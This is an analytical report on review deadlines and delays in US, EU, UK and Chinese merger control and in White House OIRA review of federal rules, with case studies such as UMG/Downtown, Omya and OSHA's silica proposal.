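At the 2020 rate, the agencies would have sent about 104 Second Requests in 2021 instead of 66. First-stage investigations also grew more slowly than the number of deals. Morgan Lewis' *Biden Administration's HSR Data* (2024) counts 169 in fiscal 2020 and 270 in 2021, so the share of deals that either agency investigated fell from 10.7 to 7.9 percent.

The agencies first responded by suspending early termination on 4 February 2021. Covington's *Early Termination of HSR Waiting Periods Temporarily Suspended* (2021) quotes their reasons as the "unprecedented volume" of filings and a "challenging transition period", since President Biden had just taken office. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chairwoman, defended the pause as a response to unusual circumstances, according to Competition Policy International's *FTC, DOJ Temporarily Suspend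 Practice of Early Terminations*. Two other commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, objected that earlier changes of leadership and rises in filings had not led to a suspension. Paul, Weiss' *FTC and DOJ Temporarily Suspend Early Terminations of HSR Waiting Period* (2021) reports their worry that the pause would delay harmless deals, since the agencies had historically granted early termination to roughly half of notified deals.

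The agencies had said the suspension of early terminations would be brief, but they granted few until fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2022 they granted five of 1,345 requests, whereas at the fiscal 2020 rate they would have granted about 1,000. The suspension spared staff the work of clearing harmless deals quickly, but it did not lengthen the review of suspicious ones, because every deal could still close on day 31 unless an agency sent a Second Request.

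### Closing at their own risk

The FTC's *Adjusting merger review to deal with the surge in merger filings* (3 August 2021) described a "tidal wave" of filings that was straining the agency's capacity to investigate deals before the statutory deadlines. When the FTC could not finish in time, it would now send the companies a standard letter to tell them that its investigation remained open and that it might later find the deal unlawful. Companies that closed anyway would do so "at their own risk". The FTC added in a press release that it might then seek to undo the deal.

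The FTC's warning letters did not change the law, as Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty Into the HSR Review Process* (2021) points out, but most companies had treated the review as over once the waiting period ended. Davis Polk's *FTC to issue "Warning Letters"* explains that some buyers' contracts excused them from closing while an investigation was pending, so a letter that left the investigation open might let them delay.

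A warning letter gave the staff more time to investigate, but it did not extend the ban on closing, which is the part of the waiting period that protects competition. If the staff later found a serious problem, they would have to deal with two companies that had already combined, as officials did before 1976.

Wilson (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, argued six days after the announcement that by sending the letters, the FTC had gone back on a compromise Congress had made. Companies had accepted advance notice, a compulsory wait and sometimes millions of dollars in document costs. In return, they could be fairly confident that the government would leave a reviewed deal alone. Some even notified deals they did not have to report, to gain that confidence. Wilson thought that keeping investigations open whenever filings surged would deter good mergers along with bad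 ones, and that an agency that needed more money or a different law should ask Congress for it.

Wilson also complained that in May the Commission had disregarded a timing agreement that companies had voluntarily extended several times. The owner of 7-Eleven was buying petrol stations from Marathon Petroleum. By her account, all the commissioners had reason to believe the deal was illegal, but the FTC still failed to order the sale of any stations, so the extra time did not produce a remedy. Companies will be slower to sign such agreements if they doubt that the agency will keep its side.

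Wilson doubted that the number of filings explained the strain. Companies had reported 273 deals a month over the previous year, compared with an average of 359 a month from 1996 to 2000, and the Justice Department seemed to be keeping up. Both comparisons are weaker than they look. The late 1990s figures include many smaller deals because Congress had not yet raised the size threshold for reporting. In a post the following month, the FTC said that it had about two-thirds of the staff it had forty years earlier, and that each investigation involved far more electronic documents than in the 1990s.

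The Justice Department issued 23 Second Requests in fiscal 2021, two fewer than the year before, although filings had more than doubled. The FTC's Second Requests rose from 23 to 43. An agency can meet its deadlines by investigating fewer deals in depth, so the Department's apparent ease is weak evidence that its workload was manageable.

Wilson's argument about the standard of review was stronger. The agencies had issued Second Requests for between 2.2 and 3.9 percent of reportable deals a year in the 2010s, and she estimated that roughly 95 percent of deals were benign or beneficial. She argued that if officials began to suspect 10 or 15 percent of deals, they would create their own backlog. In its September post, the FTC announced that Second Requests might now also cover a merger's effects on workers and related markets, and the role of investment firms. It argued that narrow reviews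 had let harmful deals through. That may be true, but the FTC was short of staff and had chosen to make each long investigation larger.

### Other reasons for the falling share

A shortage of reviewers is the obvious explanation for the drop from 3.0 to 1.9 percent, and longer-term data give it some support. Equitable Growth (2019) found that merger filings rose by nearly 80 percent between 2010 and 2018 while enforcement actions stayed at around 40 a year. Second Requests have also stayed between 37 and 66 a year since 2016, regardless of the number of filings. We would expect figures like these if the reviewer could handle only a limited number of long cases.

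But the share of deals investigated was already falling before the surge. Morgan Lewis calculates that the agencies opened investigations into 16.9 percent of deals in 2013 and 11.7 percent in 2019, and that Second Requests fell from 3.7 to 3.0 percent of deals over the same years. The surge made this decline steeper. The long decline might reflect shrinking capacity, as the FTC maintained, or a gradual change in what officials considered worth investigating.

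An influx of small, harmless deals probably doesn't explain the lower share of deals that received Second Requests, because deals of $1 billion or more rose from 14.8 percent of the total in fiscal 2020 to 16.9 percent in 2021 and 20.2 percent in 2022. In 2021 the agencies sent Second Requests to 4.7 percent of deals above $1 billion and 0.9 percent of those below $300 million, so the shift toward large deals should have raised the overall rate. The new deals may still have been less likely to harm competition for some other reason, for instance if more of the buyers had no business in the target's market.

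Overload explains the years after the surge less well. Filings fell by more than 40 percent in fiscal 2023, and Morgan Lewis reports that the FTC's budget rose from $376.5 million to $430 million and the Antitrust Division's from $200 million to $225 million. Yet the agencies issued only 37 Second Requests, the fewest in the ten-year record. Staff may still have been busy with investigations and lawsuits from the surge, since a Second Request takes up their time long after the agency sends it. The agencies received almost the same number of filings in 2024 and 2025, but issued 59 Second Requests in 2024 and 41 in 2025. That drop of 18 is as large as the rise during the surge, and the change of administration in January 2025 is a more likely cause than the caseload.

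These numbers don't show how many harmful mergers got through in 2021, because deals that nobody investigated left no enforcement record. The agencies took 50 enforcement actions in fiscal 2022, up from 32 the year before and the most in ten years. Many of those actions probably concerned deals filed during the surge, so officials did catch some of the worst ones.

### More time or more information

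Khan and two fellow commissioners, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, asked Congress to modernise the Act. Khan wrote that Congress had set the waiting periods when it expected around 150 notifications a year, "rather than 150 per month". Companies reported 1,805 deals in fiscal 2023, or about 150 a month. But notifications had already exceeded the forecast in the Act's first full year, and Congress kept the initial thirty-day period when it amended the Act in 2000. A longer initial period would delay the roughly nine in ten deals that neither agency investigates, unless the agencies resumed granting early termination freely.

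The FTC could change the filing form without Congress. It adopted a new form in October 2024, and companies had to use it from 10 February 2025. They had to provide more information about the deal, their own structure and the markets in which they competed. The agencies wanted enough information at the start to pick out the risky deals within the first thirty days. Triage would have been quicker because staff would have had less to find out by phone. Companies reported 213 deals in February 2025 and 75 in March, the fewest in any month since mid-2020, presumably because many had hurried to file before the new form took effect.

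After the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, a federal district court in Texas struck down the new form on 12 February 2026. The court ruled that the FTC lacked authority for the form and had adopted it arbitrarily, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. District Court Vacates FTC’s 2024 HSR Filing Rule* (2026). The FTC estimated that the new form cost companies about three times as much to complete as the old one. Across the 3,514 filings of fiscal 2023, Greenberg Traurig reports, that came to about $139.3 million, or nearly $40,000 a filing. The court also found that the FTC had not linked the illegal mergers it missed to flaws in the old form. It further objected that the FTC investigates only about 8 percent of reported mergers, so the other 92 percent of filers would pay more and get nothing for it, according to Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update*.

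The 92 percent figure is a weak argument against a screening form. A reviewer has to collect information from harmless applicants to find out that they are harmless, and a company that clears up a doubt on the form may avoid a refiling. The cost is a more serious objection. If the old form accounted for a third of the $139.3 million, the new one added about $93 million a year, as much as 22 average Second Requests cost. The agencies issued 37 in fiscal 2023, so the form would have had to prevent more than half of them to pay for itself in document costs alone. That calculation leaves out the months of delay saved and, more importantly, any harmful merger that a better first look would have stopped. The FTC had difficulty in court because it could not point to such mergers.

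The new form remained in use while the FTC asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, to suspend the ruling. Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* (2026) reports that the court refused on 19 March 2026, and the old form came back. The agencies still considered the old form inadequate for modern mergers, and a few days later they asked the public how to improve the new form.

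On 26 May the Fifth Circuit paused the appeal at the FTC's request, which the Chamber did not oppose. The pause lasts until 31 December 2026, with progress reports every 60 days, according to MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026) reports that the FTC told the court it was seriously considering changes to the requirements and aimed to publish any proposal by the end of the year. Until the FTC adopts a new rule or wins the appeal, companies may file on the old form, and the agencies' staff must use it to identify risky deals within the same thirty days.

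## Merger clocks in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates large mergers and decides whether to approve them, approve them with conditions or prohibit them. An American agency, by contrast, has to persuade a judge to stop a merger. Companies that disagree with the Commission's decision have to take it to court, and they cannot close a deal until it is approved. The member states gave the Commission this power reluctantly in 1989, and because some doubted that it could act in time, they set deadlines that it cannot waive. If the Commission misses one, the law treats the merger as approved, which lawyers call deemed clearance.

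### Deadlines in working days

The EU Merger Regulation gives the Commission 25 working days from a complete notification to decide whether a deal raises "serious doubts" about competition. The Commission has 35 working days if the companies offer remedies, such as selling a factory, or if a member state asks to handle the case. If the doubts remain, the Commission opens an in-depth investigation, which lasts 90 working days. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025), fewer than 4 percent of notified deals reach an in-depth investigation, and companies withdraw another 2 percent beforehand.

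If the companies offer remedies on or after the 55th working day of the in-depth investigation, it lasts 15 working days longer. The companies and the Commission can also agree to extend it by up to 20 working days. The companies may request this once, within the first 15 working days, or the Commission may propose it later with their consent. With both extensions, the investigation can last up to 125 working days, or about six months. The Commission cannot extend it merely because its work is behind schedule.

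If the Commission misses its deadline at either stage, the merger is deemed cleared. The companies then have an approval, which American companies do not get when their waiting period runs out. They also risk a larger penalty for closing early, since the Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their turnover. American law shortens the wait for cash tender offers. The EU does not shorten it for public bids, but it lets a bidder buy the shares straight away if the bidder notifies the Commission promptly. In general, the bidder may not vote those shares until the review ends.

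### Stopping the clock

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023), the Commission can get more time without the companies' consent only if a company is at fault. Officials usually begin with a simple request for information that sets a deadline. If the company misses the deadline or answers only in part, the Commission can adopt a formal decision ordering it to answer, which stops the clock from the original deadline. The pause ends when complete and correct information arrives, or when the Commission tells the companies it no longer needs the information. The Commission can also stop the clock if a company refuses an inspection or fails to report an important change in the facts.

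Unlike a Second Request, a European request for information stops the clock only if the companies answer late. But the Commission sets the deadline, and a short deadline for a long list of questions makes a pause more likely.

Universal Music Group agreed in December 2024 to buy Downtown, a music services company, for $775 million. The European Commission's *Prior notification of a concentration* (2025) dates the filing to 16 June 2025. EU Reporter's *Commission sends Statement of Objections over proposed acquisition of Downtown by UMG* dates the start of the in-depth investigation to 22 July, the 25th working day after the filing.

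| Date | Event | Commission's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2025 | Universal files | 22 July 2025 |
| 22 July 2025 | In-depth investigation opens | 26 November 2025 |
| By 29 July 2025 | Universal asks for ten more working days | 10 December 2025 |
| 2 September 2025 | Clock stops | None |
| 17 October 2025 | Clock restarts | 6 February 2026 |
| 13 February 2026 | Commission approves the deal on conditions | |

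Reuters' *EU deadline on Downtown deal extended to December 10* (2025) reports that the company itself requested the ten extra days. Music Business Worldwide's *EU restarts probe into UMG's Downtown deal* (2025) reports that the Commission stopped the clock while it waited for information, and Music Week's *European Commission resumes investigation into UMG's Downtown acquisition* gives the restart date. The pause covered 34 working days, and the deadline moved by the same number, not counting the Commission's Christmas closure. Officials had 72 working days left both before and after the pause, so they formally gained no time, but they could keep questioning Universal's rivals while the clock was stopped.

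The European Commission approved Universal's acquisition of Downtown a week after the last published deadline. Universal had promised to sell Curve, Downtown's platform for calculating royalties, according to the Commission's *Commission approves UMG's acquisition of Downtown, subject to conditions* (2026). The most likely explanation for the delay is that Universal made this offer late, which would have added 15 working days and moved the deadline to 27 February. Without some extension, Universal could have closed on 7 February and kept Curve.

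### A pause that both sides wanted

A longer pause began that autumn, in the review of a bid by MMG, a mining company controlled by China's state-owned Minmetals, to buy Anglo American's nickel business in Brazil for up to $500 million. The Commission feared that MMG would divert ferronickel, an ingredient of stainless steel, away from European producers. It opened an in-depth investigation in early November 2025 with a deadline of 20 March 2026 (MT Newswires, 2025, *EU Starts Probe on MMG's $500-Million Acquisition of Anglo American's Nickel Operations*). It stopped the clock on 24 November and restarted it in August 2026, after nearly nine months (Hirst, 2026, *MMG sees EU restart probe of Brazilian nickel mine acquisition*).

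Miningmx's *EU pauses investigation of Anglo, MMG nickel deal* attributes the pause to the companies' failure to supply information on time. In *MMG sees EU pause probe into Anglo American's Nickel Brazil deal* (Comte and Hirst, 2025), MMG said it had agreed on the pause with the Commission while it gathered the information. Both accounts can be true, because a company can miss a deadline on purpose with the officials' approval. The resulting pause can last any length of time, although the regulation limits agreed extensions to 20 working days.

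Companies can have good reasons to want a pause. A reviewer that has to decide with little information might prohibit the merger, and extra weeks allow time to negotiate remedies. Ormosi's *Tactical Dilatory Practice in Litigation* found that merging companies in Europe may challenge information requests tactically, to gain time to settle and avoid a long in-depth investigation. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reviewer imposed a pause on the companies or the companies wanted it.

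After the restart, the Commission had until 30 November 2026 to decide. It moved the deadline to 21 December after MMG offered binding supply commitments, according to *Европейская комиссия продлила изучение сделки по покупке MMG бразильских активов Anglo American* (2026), in the Russian trade journal Металлургический бюллетень. EconoTimes' *EU Extends Review of MMG's Up-to-$500 Million Anglo American Nickel Deal* (2026) reports a further move to 27 January 2027. The extensions are 15 and 20 working days, exactly what the regulation allows for late remedies and for an agreed extension. If they were made on those grounds, the investigation will reach its limit of 125 working days on 27 January, almost fifteen months after it opened, and only another pause could delay the decision further.

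### Omya and the limits on a pause

The leading case on how far the Commission may go is *Omya v Commission* (2009), decided by the Court of First Instance, the EU court that then heard such challenges. According to the judgment, Omya, a Swiss producer of a mineral used to fill and coat paper, agreed in January 2005 to buy several European plants from its rival J.M. Huber.

The Commission was building a database of every shipment by the main suppliers from 2002 to 2004, partly for a statistical study of whether customers switched between products. On 1 December 2005 it asked Omya to clarify its data. Omya missed the deadline, and on 9 December the Commission stopped the clock. Omya finished answering on 3 January. The Commission wrote that the data were complete, restarted the clock from 4 January and set a new deadline of 31 March. The next day it told Omya that it intended to approve the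 deal.

Some member states and competitors then objected. At a meeting on 22 February, national officials questioned the statistical study. The Commission's staff checked the data again, found inconsistencies and began emailing Omya about them. On 3 March they proposed an agreed extension of 20 working days, and said that if Omya refused, the Commission could stop the clock by decision. Omya refused. On 8 March the Commission sent Omya 4 general and 119 specific questions and declared that the clock had been stopped since 8 December.

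The backdating mattered more than the questions because it wiped out all the working days counted since 4 January. Omya answered on 21 March, so almost eleven weeks were not counted, whereas the extension it had refused would have added four. The Commission used the extra time to issue formal objections in May. It approved the deal in July, with conditions it had not planned to impose in January.

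Omya argued that the errors were trivial and that the Commission had really wanted time to pursue the new complaints. Omya's consultants compared the January data with a version that left out the doubtful entries and found no material difference in the averages. The court was not persuaded. In the consultants' own figures, the average distance by ship differed by 28 percent, and prices for certain plants and products differed by more than 10 percent. The Commission's study compared individual plants, so similar overall averages did not show that the errors were trivial.

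The court accepted that the Commission may demand only information that is necessary for its decision. The test is what officials could reasonably have thought necessary when they asked, so a company cannot defeat a request by showing that they never used the answers. To demand corrections, the Commission must show a risk that the errors could significantly affect its assessment. The court refused to read these conditions strictly, because speed had to be reconciled with accurate data. It also did not consider a long pause disproportionate, because the length depended on when the company answered.

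Omya had to prove with objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the Commission had acted to gain time. Even an improper aim would not have been enough if the main aim was proper. An internal email described "serious inconsistencies" that needed correcting, and Commission files showed that staff had used the corrected data. One official had systematically looked for errors, but the court considered this a normal way to check a dataset. Omya lost on every point, and the European Commission welcomed the judgment in *Commission welcomes Court of First Instance judgment confirming its suspension decision* (2009).

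The evidence supports the ruling on the errors but is less reassuring about the Commission's use of its power to stop the clock. The Commission had treated the file as complete and reopened it only after others objected, and the court excused the superficial first check because merger review is "necessarily based on trust". Officials who need more time and have a large dataset from the company can usually find real mistakes in it. Stopping the clock merely to gain time remains unlawful, but a company can seldom prove that motive. The judgment also came in February 2009, more than two and a half years after the Commission had approved the deal, so winning would not have shortened the review.

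### Talks before the clock starts

The formal deadlines cover only part of the wait. Before filing, companies usually discuss a draft with the Commission, and no rule limits how long this takes. The talks are meant to help the companies, and the 2023 implementing regulation provides for them at the companies' request, informally and in strict confidence.

Companies could skip the talks, but they would risk submitting an incomplete filing. A filing that is incomplete in any material respect does not start the clock, and one with wrong or misleading information counts as incomplete. The Commission may also set a later starting date if important new facts come to light. Companies would therefore rather learn that a draft is incomplete before the deal becomes a public case. The talks also let officials keep asking questions without using up any of their 25 days.

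Nobody has to publish when the talks began, but the dates of known cases set an outer limit on how long they lasted. Omya filed on 4 August 2005 (European Commission, 2006), 78 days after the Commission agreed on 18 May to take the case. Universal filed six months after agreeing to buy Downtown, though part of that time went on a request by the Netherlands, joined by Austria, for the Commission to take the case. MMG disclosed its purchase in February 2025. Since the first stage lasts at most 35 working days, MMG cannot have filed before about mid-September unless the clock had already stopped once, so roughly seven months passed before it filed. These periods include the companies' own preparation, and these were difficult deals, so simple ones presumably move faster.

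An overloaded Commission can use this stage to delay cases. In spring 2020, when the pandemic sent officials home, it had no power to suspend its deadlines for its own convenience, so it encouraged companies to delay their notifications where possible, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Merger Control in Times of COVID-19* (2020). Denmark delayed cases openly. A minister ordered a 14-day suspension of the time limits, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Agency's *Time limits for merger control are suspended for 14 days* (2020). The order delayed every pending case, but it had a stated length and the minister was accountable for it. The Commission's request did not affect cases already under review, but it had no end date, and companies that expected to need the Commission's goodwill could hardly ignore it.

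### China's power to stop the clock

China's Anti-Monopoly Law allows 30 days for a preliminary review, 90 for a full review and, in some cases, up to 60 more, for a maximum of 180 calendar days. If the authority has not decided by the deadline, the companies may complete the merger. As in the European Union, the clock starts only when officials accept the filing as complete.

Until 2022, Chinese law did not let the regulator stop the review clock. When a difficult case neared day 180, the companies would withdraw their notification and file it again to start a new count. Refiling was formally voluntary, but the alternative was likely to be a prohibition. Some deals were refiled more than once. Each refiling could add up to 180 days, compared with thirty in the United States.

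The amended law, in force since 1 August 2022, lets the authority stop the clock if the companies fail to supply required documents, if new facts emerge that matter greatly to the review and need checking, or if proposed conditions need further assessment and the companies ask for a pause. The clock resumes where it stopped once the reason no longer applies.

The new-facts ground goes further than anything in the EU rules because it does not require the company to be at fault. A competitor's complaint like those in Omya's case might be enough, even if the authority has found no errors in the company's data. The law does not limit the length of a pause. The change has some advantages for companies, which keep the days already counted and must receive written notice that the clock has stopped. But the authority no longer needs their cooperation to delay a decision. Under the old practice, a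 company could refuse to withdraw and force a decision by day 180.

### British targets

The United Kingdom does not require companies to notify mergers. Many do so anyway, because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a completed deal and order the buyer to run the two businesses separately while it investigates. Once it accepts a notification as complete, the CMA has 40 working days to decide whether to open an in-depth investigation, which lasts 24 weeks and may run for eight more. If it makes no decision within the 40 days, it can no longer open one. It can extend the period if a company fails to answer a formal demand for information.

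In the UK, as in Brussels, talks before filing have no legal limit, and they had come to average 65 working days. In 2025, under government pressure to support economic growth, the CMA set itself a target of 40. It also promised to clear straightforward cases within 25 working days of filing instead of 35. A simple deal that took the full time at both stages would be cleared 65 working days, or thirteen weeks, after talks began.

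These are targets for the organisation, so a company whose talks reach day 90 gets no approval and no right to start the clock. Still, the CMA is measuring the stage that statutory deadlines leave out, and its managers have to explain a bad average. Quick clearances of easy deals can offset very long talks over a few hard ones in that average. Amendments that took effect in January 2025 should reduce the caseload a little, because they raised the main turnover threshold for review from £70 million to £100 million.

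Under UK law, a buyer that loses patience can end its talks with the CMA, close the deal and accept the risk that the CMA will investigate and make it sell what it has bought. EU and Chinese law do not offer this option.

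## White House review of federal rules

In the United States, government agencies, like merging companies, must wait while a government office reviews their plans. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes an important new rule, for example, it must send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), an office of about sixty people within the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The EPA cannot publish the rule until OIRA has finished. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993 and which still governs the process, gives OIRA 90 days, but OIRA has held some drafts for years.

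### What OIRA checks

Congress created OIRA in 1980 to reduce federal paperwork. President Reagan assigned it to review regulations the next year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025), and the arrangement has stayed largely the same since. The review covers only "significant" rules. According to ASPE's *Executive Order #12866*, the health department's copy of the order, these include rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, rules that interfere with another agency's plans, and rules that raise "novel legal or policy issues". Each agency lists the planned rules it considers significant, and OIRA has ten working days to add others.

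OIRA's staff check whether a draft fits the president's policies and, for the most expensive rules, whether the agency's estimate of costs and benefits is sound. They also send the draft to other departments that might object. Significant rules usually go through this review twice, as a proposal before the public comments and again in final form.

The review comes before publication because changes are much harder afterwards. An agency generally has to propose a new rule to change a final one, and even a published proposal publicly commits the administration to a policy the president may not support. Congress can also reject rules, but only after agencies issue them.

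### Ninety days and two extensions

Under section 6(b) of the order, OIRA has 90 calendar days to review a rule after the agency submits its draft and analysis. If OIRA has already reviewed the same material and the facts have not changed, it has 45 days. The budget director can approve one extension, in writing, of up to 30 days. The review can also be extended at the agency head's request, and the order sets no limit on that extension.

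The clause joins these two numbered routes with "and", and readers disagree about what this means. The Center for Progressive Reform, whose scholars are critical of OIRA, reads the clause as allowing a single extension, so that no review can exceed 120 days. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center and the Congressional Research Service treat the routes as alternatives. So does OIRA, which accepts open-ended requests from agency heads. The numbering supports OIRA's reading, but on that reading the 30-day limit hardly matters.

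The second route protects the agency less than it appears to. OIRA cannot use it unless the agency head asks, but The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* reports that OIRA often asks agencies to make the request. An agency head whom the president appointed has little reason to refuse. If the agency insisted on an answer, OIRA could return the draft with a letter explaining what was wrong with it. These letters are generally public, and *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, by Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, describes them as typically a last resort. Extending the review quietly spares both offices the embarrassment of a public letter.

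When merger officials ask a buyer to refile, the buyer can refuse and force them to decide by day thirty whether to issue a Second Request. An agency head who refuses a request from OIRA has no comparable way to force a decision.

The Center for Effective Government, a group that campaigned against OIRA's delays, explains that an agency may publish its rule if the 90 days run out without a response. Clark's later guidance, however, tells agencies that they may publish a significant rule only after OIRA has concluded its review. Few agency heads would invoke the 90-day limit against the president's own staff, so in practice a late rule stays blocked. OIRA faces no penalty for being late.

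*Presidential Influence over Agency Rulemaking Through Regulatory Review* (Ketcham-Colwill, 2015) describes the process as one of "indefinite delay" without transparency or accountability. One reply is that OIRA and most of the agencies work for the same president, who can tell either of them to hurry, so the 90 days are closer to an internal target than a right. That answers the objection to delay but not the one to secrecy. When a review lasts two years at the agency's formal request, outsiders can't tell whether the agency needed the time, OIRA disliked the rule, or the president wanted to shelve it for a while.

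### The silica proposal

Workers breathe in silica dust when they cut stone or concrete, and it can cause an incurable lung disease. On 14 February 2011, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sent OIRA a proposal for stricter limits. The 90 days ended on 15 May. By then, according to Safety+Health's *OMB extends review of OSHA’s silica rule*, officials had held five meetings with unions, companies and scientists, and OMB had extended the review. The White House's *Meeting Record* (2011) for 31 March lists people from the foundry industry, the chemical industry's silica panel and the minerals company Unimin.

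With a single 30-day extension, OIRA's review of the silica proposal would have ended on 14 June 2011. In February 2012 the trade magazine published a column titled *Happy birthday, OMB review of crystalline silica*. The review took two and a half years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Delayed Rule to Protect Workers from Harmful Silica Dust* (2013), or about ten times the normal limit. OSHA then still had to collect public comments on the proposal and send the final rule back to OIRA.

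Safety+Health's *The silica effect* considers possible reasons for the long review. One was that officials had spent the time developing analysis to support the rule. Celeste Monforton, a public health lecturer who had followed the case closely, thought this unlikely because OSHA does that work before it submits a rule. She also doubted that other officials had much to add, since the government's silica experts already worked for OSHA or for the federal institute that studies workplace health. Her objections weaken the technical explanations but do not show that the delay was political. Still, the review lasted through the whole 2012 presidential campaign, when the White House had a reason to avoid a fight with industry.

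### Slower reviews in 2012 and 2013

Other rules were also taking longer. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how government works, asked the consultant Curtis Copeland to find out how long OIRA's reviews took. The averages below come from Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013), the counts of agencies from The Regulatory Review, and the counts of late reviews from the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*.

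| Period | Average review | Agencies with an average above 90 days | Reviews longer than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2011 | 50 days | 2 (in 2011) | 68 (in 2010) |
| 2012 | 79 days | 7 | 133 |
| January–June 2013 | 140 days | 17 | 93 |

Until 2012 the yearly average had never exceeded 62 days. But the typical review in early 2013 was probably much shorter than the 140-day average, because a few very old cases can raise an average a lot. If OIRA reviewed nine rules in 40 days each and one in 1,000 days, the average would be 136 days.

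The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014) also points out that these figures include a review only once it ends. The average can therefore rise because OIRA is clearing old files. The center found that the longest times began in the last quarter of 2012, when the election took place. We would expect this pattern if officials had held back awkward rules until after the vote.

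Some of the officials Copeland interviewed also said that the president's staff had been worried about issuing costly or divisive rules before the election. They blamed slow comments from other departments, a shortage of OIRA staff, and analysts who kept asking for more information with little supervision from senior managers. Officials also complained that OIRA had stretched the definition of a significant rule, and one thought the presumption was "that all rules are significant". Copeland spoke to officials from 11 agencies and did not name them, which probably made them franker. But their agencies were waiting for OIRA, so they had more reason to notice its faults than the weaknesses in their own drafts.

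The real delays were probably longer than the official ones. Copeland's interviewees described informal reviews, in which OIRA examined a draft, sometimes for months or even years, before the agency formally submitted it. Some evidence also suggested that OIRA had recorded rules as "received" later than agencies had sent them. The informal reviews, like the European Commission's talks before a merger filing, fall outside the deadline. A European company can skip those talks, but an agency that submitted a rule against OIRA's wishes would start the review in conflict with OIRA.

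In response, the Administrative Conference drafted proposals that OIRA should consider returning a rule it could not finish on time, with a public letter explaining why, and should hire more staff where necessary. The conference also wanted agencies to decide when to submit a rule. OIRA's new head, Howard Shelanski, said that reducing long reviews was a top priority. Between June 2013 and March 2014, the number of rules under review fell from 141 to 105, and the number under review for more than a year fell from 38 to 21. But OIRA's staff fell to 43 in fiscal 2015, the lowest number on record, from 90 in 1981.

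### Too few reviewers

Copeland's interviewees suspected that staffing affected how long reviews took. In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) tested this idea on more than 22,000 rules that OIRA had reviewed. They examined how far politics and the office's capacity each explained the length of a review, and whether one changed the effect of the other. OIRA was a hard test for an effect of capacity, because many scholars regard it mainly as the president's political instrument.

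Bolton and his co-authors found that politics affected how long reviews took. But reviews also took longer when OIRA was short of staff and overworked, and at such times the president was less able to speed up the rules he cared about most. Even when a president gives a rule priority, staff still have to read the analysis and settle other departments' objections.

OIRA's staffing does not vary at random. A president who dislikes regulation might both cut the office's budget and be content to let rules wait, and a statistical comparison cannot fully separate the effect of staffing from the effect of the president's preferences. The finding is convincing mainly because it also holds for priority rules. A president who wants a rule quickly has no reason to delay it, so delays to these rules are more likely to come from the office itself.

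OIRA's workload makes this plausible. A January 2025 staff directory cited by the Congressional Research Service listed 62 people, about 21 of them in the three branches named after fields of regulation, such as food, health and labour. If those 21 people had handled all the rules OIRA reviewed in 2025, each would have dealt with about 21 rules. OIRA's analysts also have to approve the forms and surveys that agencies send to the public, and more than 1,000 of these can be awaiting review at once. The Service could not tell how OIRA divides rule reviews among its branches, so the average per person is only a rough guide.

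When a merger agency is overloaded, more deals close without an investigation, as probably happened in 2021. A rule is not cleared just because OIRA's deadline has passed, so when OIRA has too few reviewers, rules wait longer. Fewer rules go unreviewed, but useful ones are delayed, which harms the people a safety rule would have protected.

### New agencies and shorter limits since 2025

For decades, presidents exempted independent agencies from the review. Congress had tried to shield these agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), from presidential control. President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025), and Clark gave the agencies until 21 April to comply in full. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions but not its supervision of banks.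 It covers the Federal Trade Commission, so any replacement for the merger filing form that a court struck down will presumably need OIRA's clearance too.

On 21 October 2025, OMB issued memo M-25-36, which shortened the review of rules that cut regulation. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* explains that OIRA should normally finish such a review within 28 days, or within 14 if the agency is repealing a rule that the administration considers plainly unlawful. These limits are presumptions, and OIRA can take longer over complex or high-impact cases and those likely to end up in court, according to Regulation Writers' *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025). The memo also offers agencies "early and substantive discussions" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process*, 2025), which would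 again take place before the review period begins.

The length of the wait now depends partly on whether a rule adds or removes regulation. This suits the administration's aims but has little to do with how much checking a rule needs, since the harm from removing a protection can be as hard to estimate as the cost of adding one. OIRA also may not have been the main source of delay. Agencies were already missing the deadlines in Trump's first regulatory agenda when the memo came out, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda*.

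Reviews still take longer than they did before 2012. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), a yearly survey from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, puts the usual length at roughly two and a half months. That is about 50% longer than the average for 1994 to 2011. OIRA carried out 449 reviews in 2025, down from 554 in 2024, and had more staff than in 2015, so workload alone does not explain the slower pace.

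OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists 128 rules still under review on 19 July 2026. Half had arrived within the previous 38 days, but 31 had been there for more than 90 days and 26 for more than 120, when even the budget director's extension would have run out. The list exaggerates the typical wait because slow reviews stay on it longer than quick ones.

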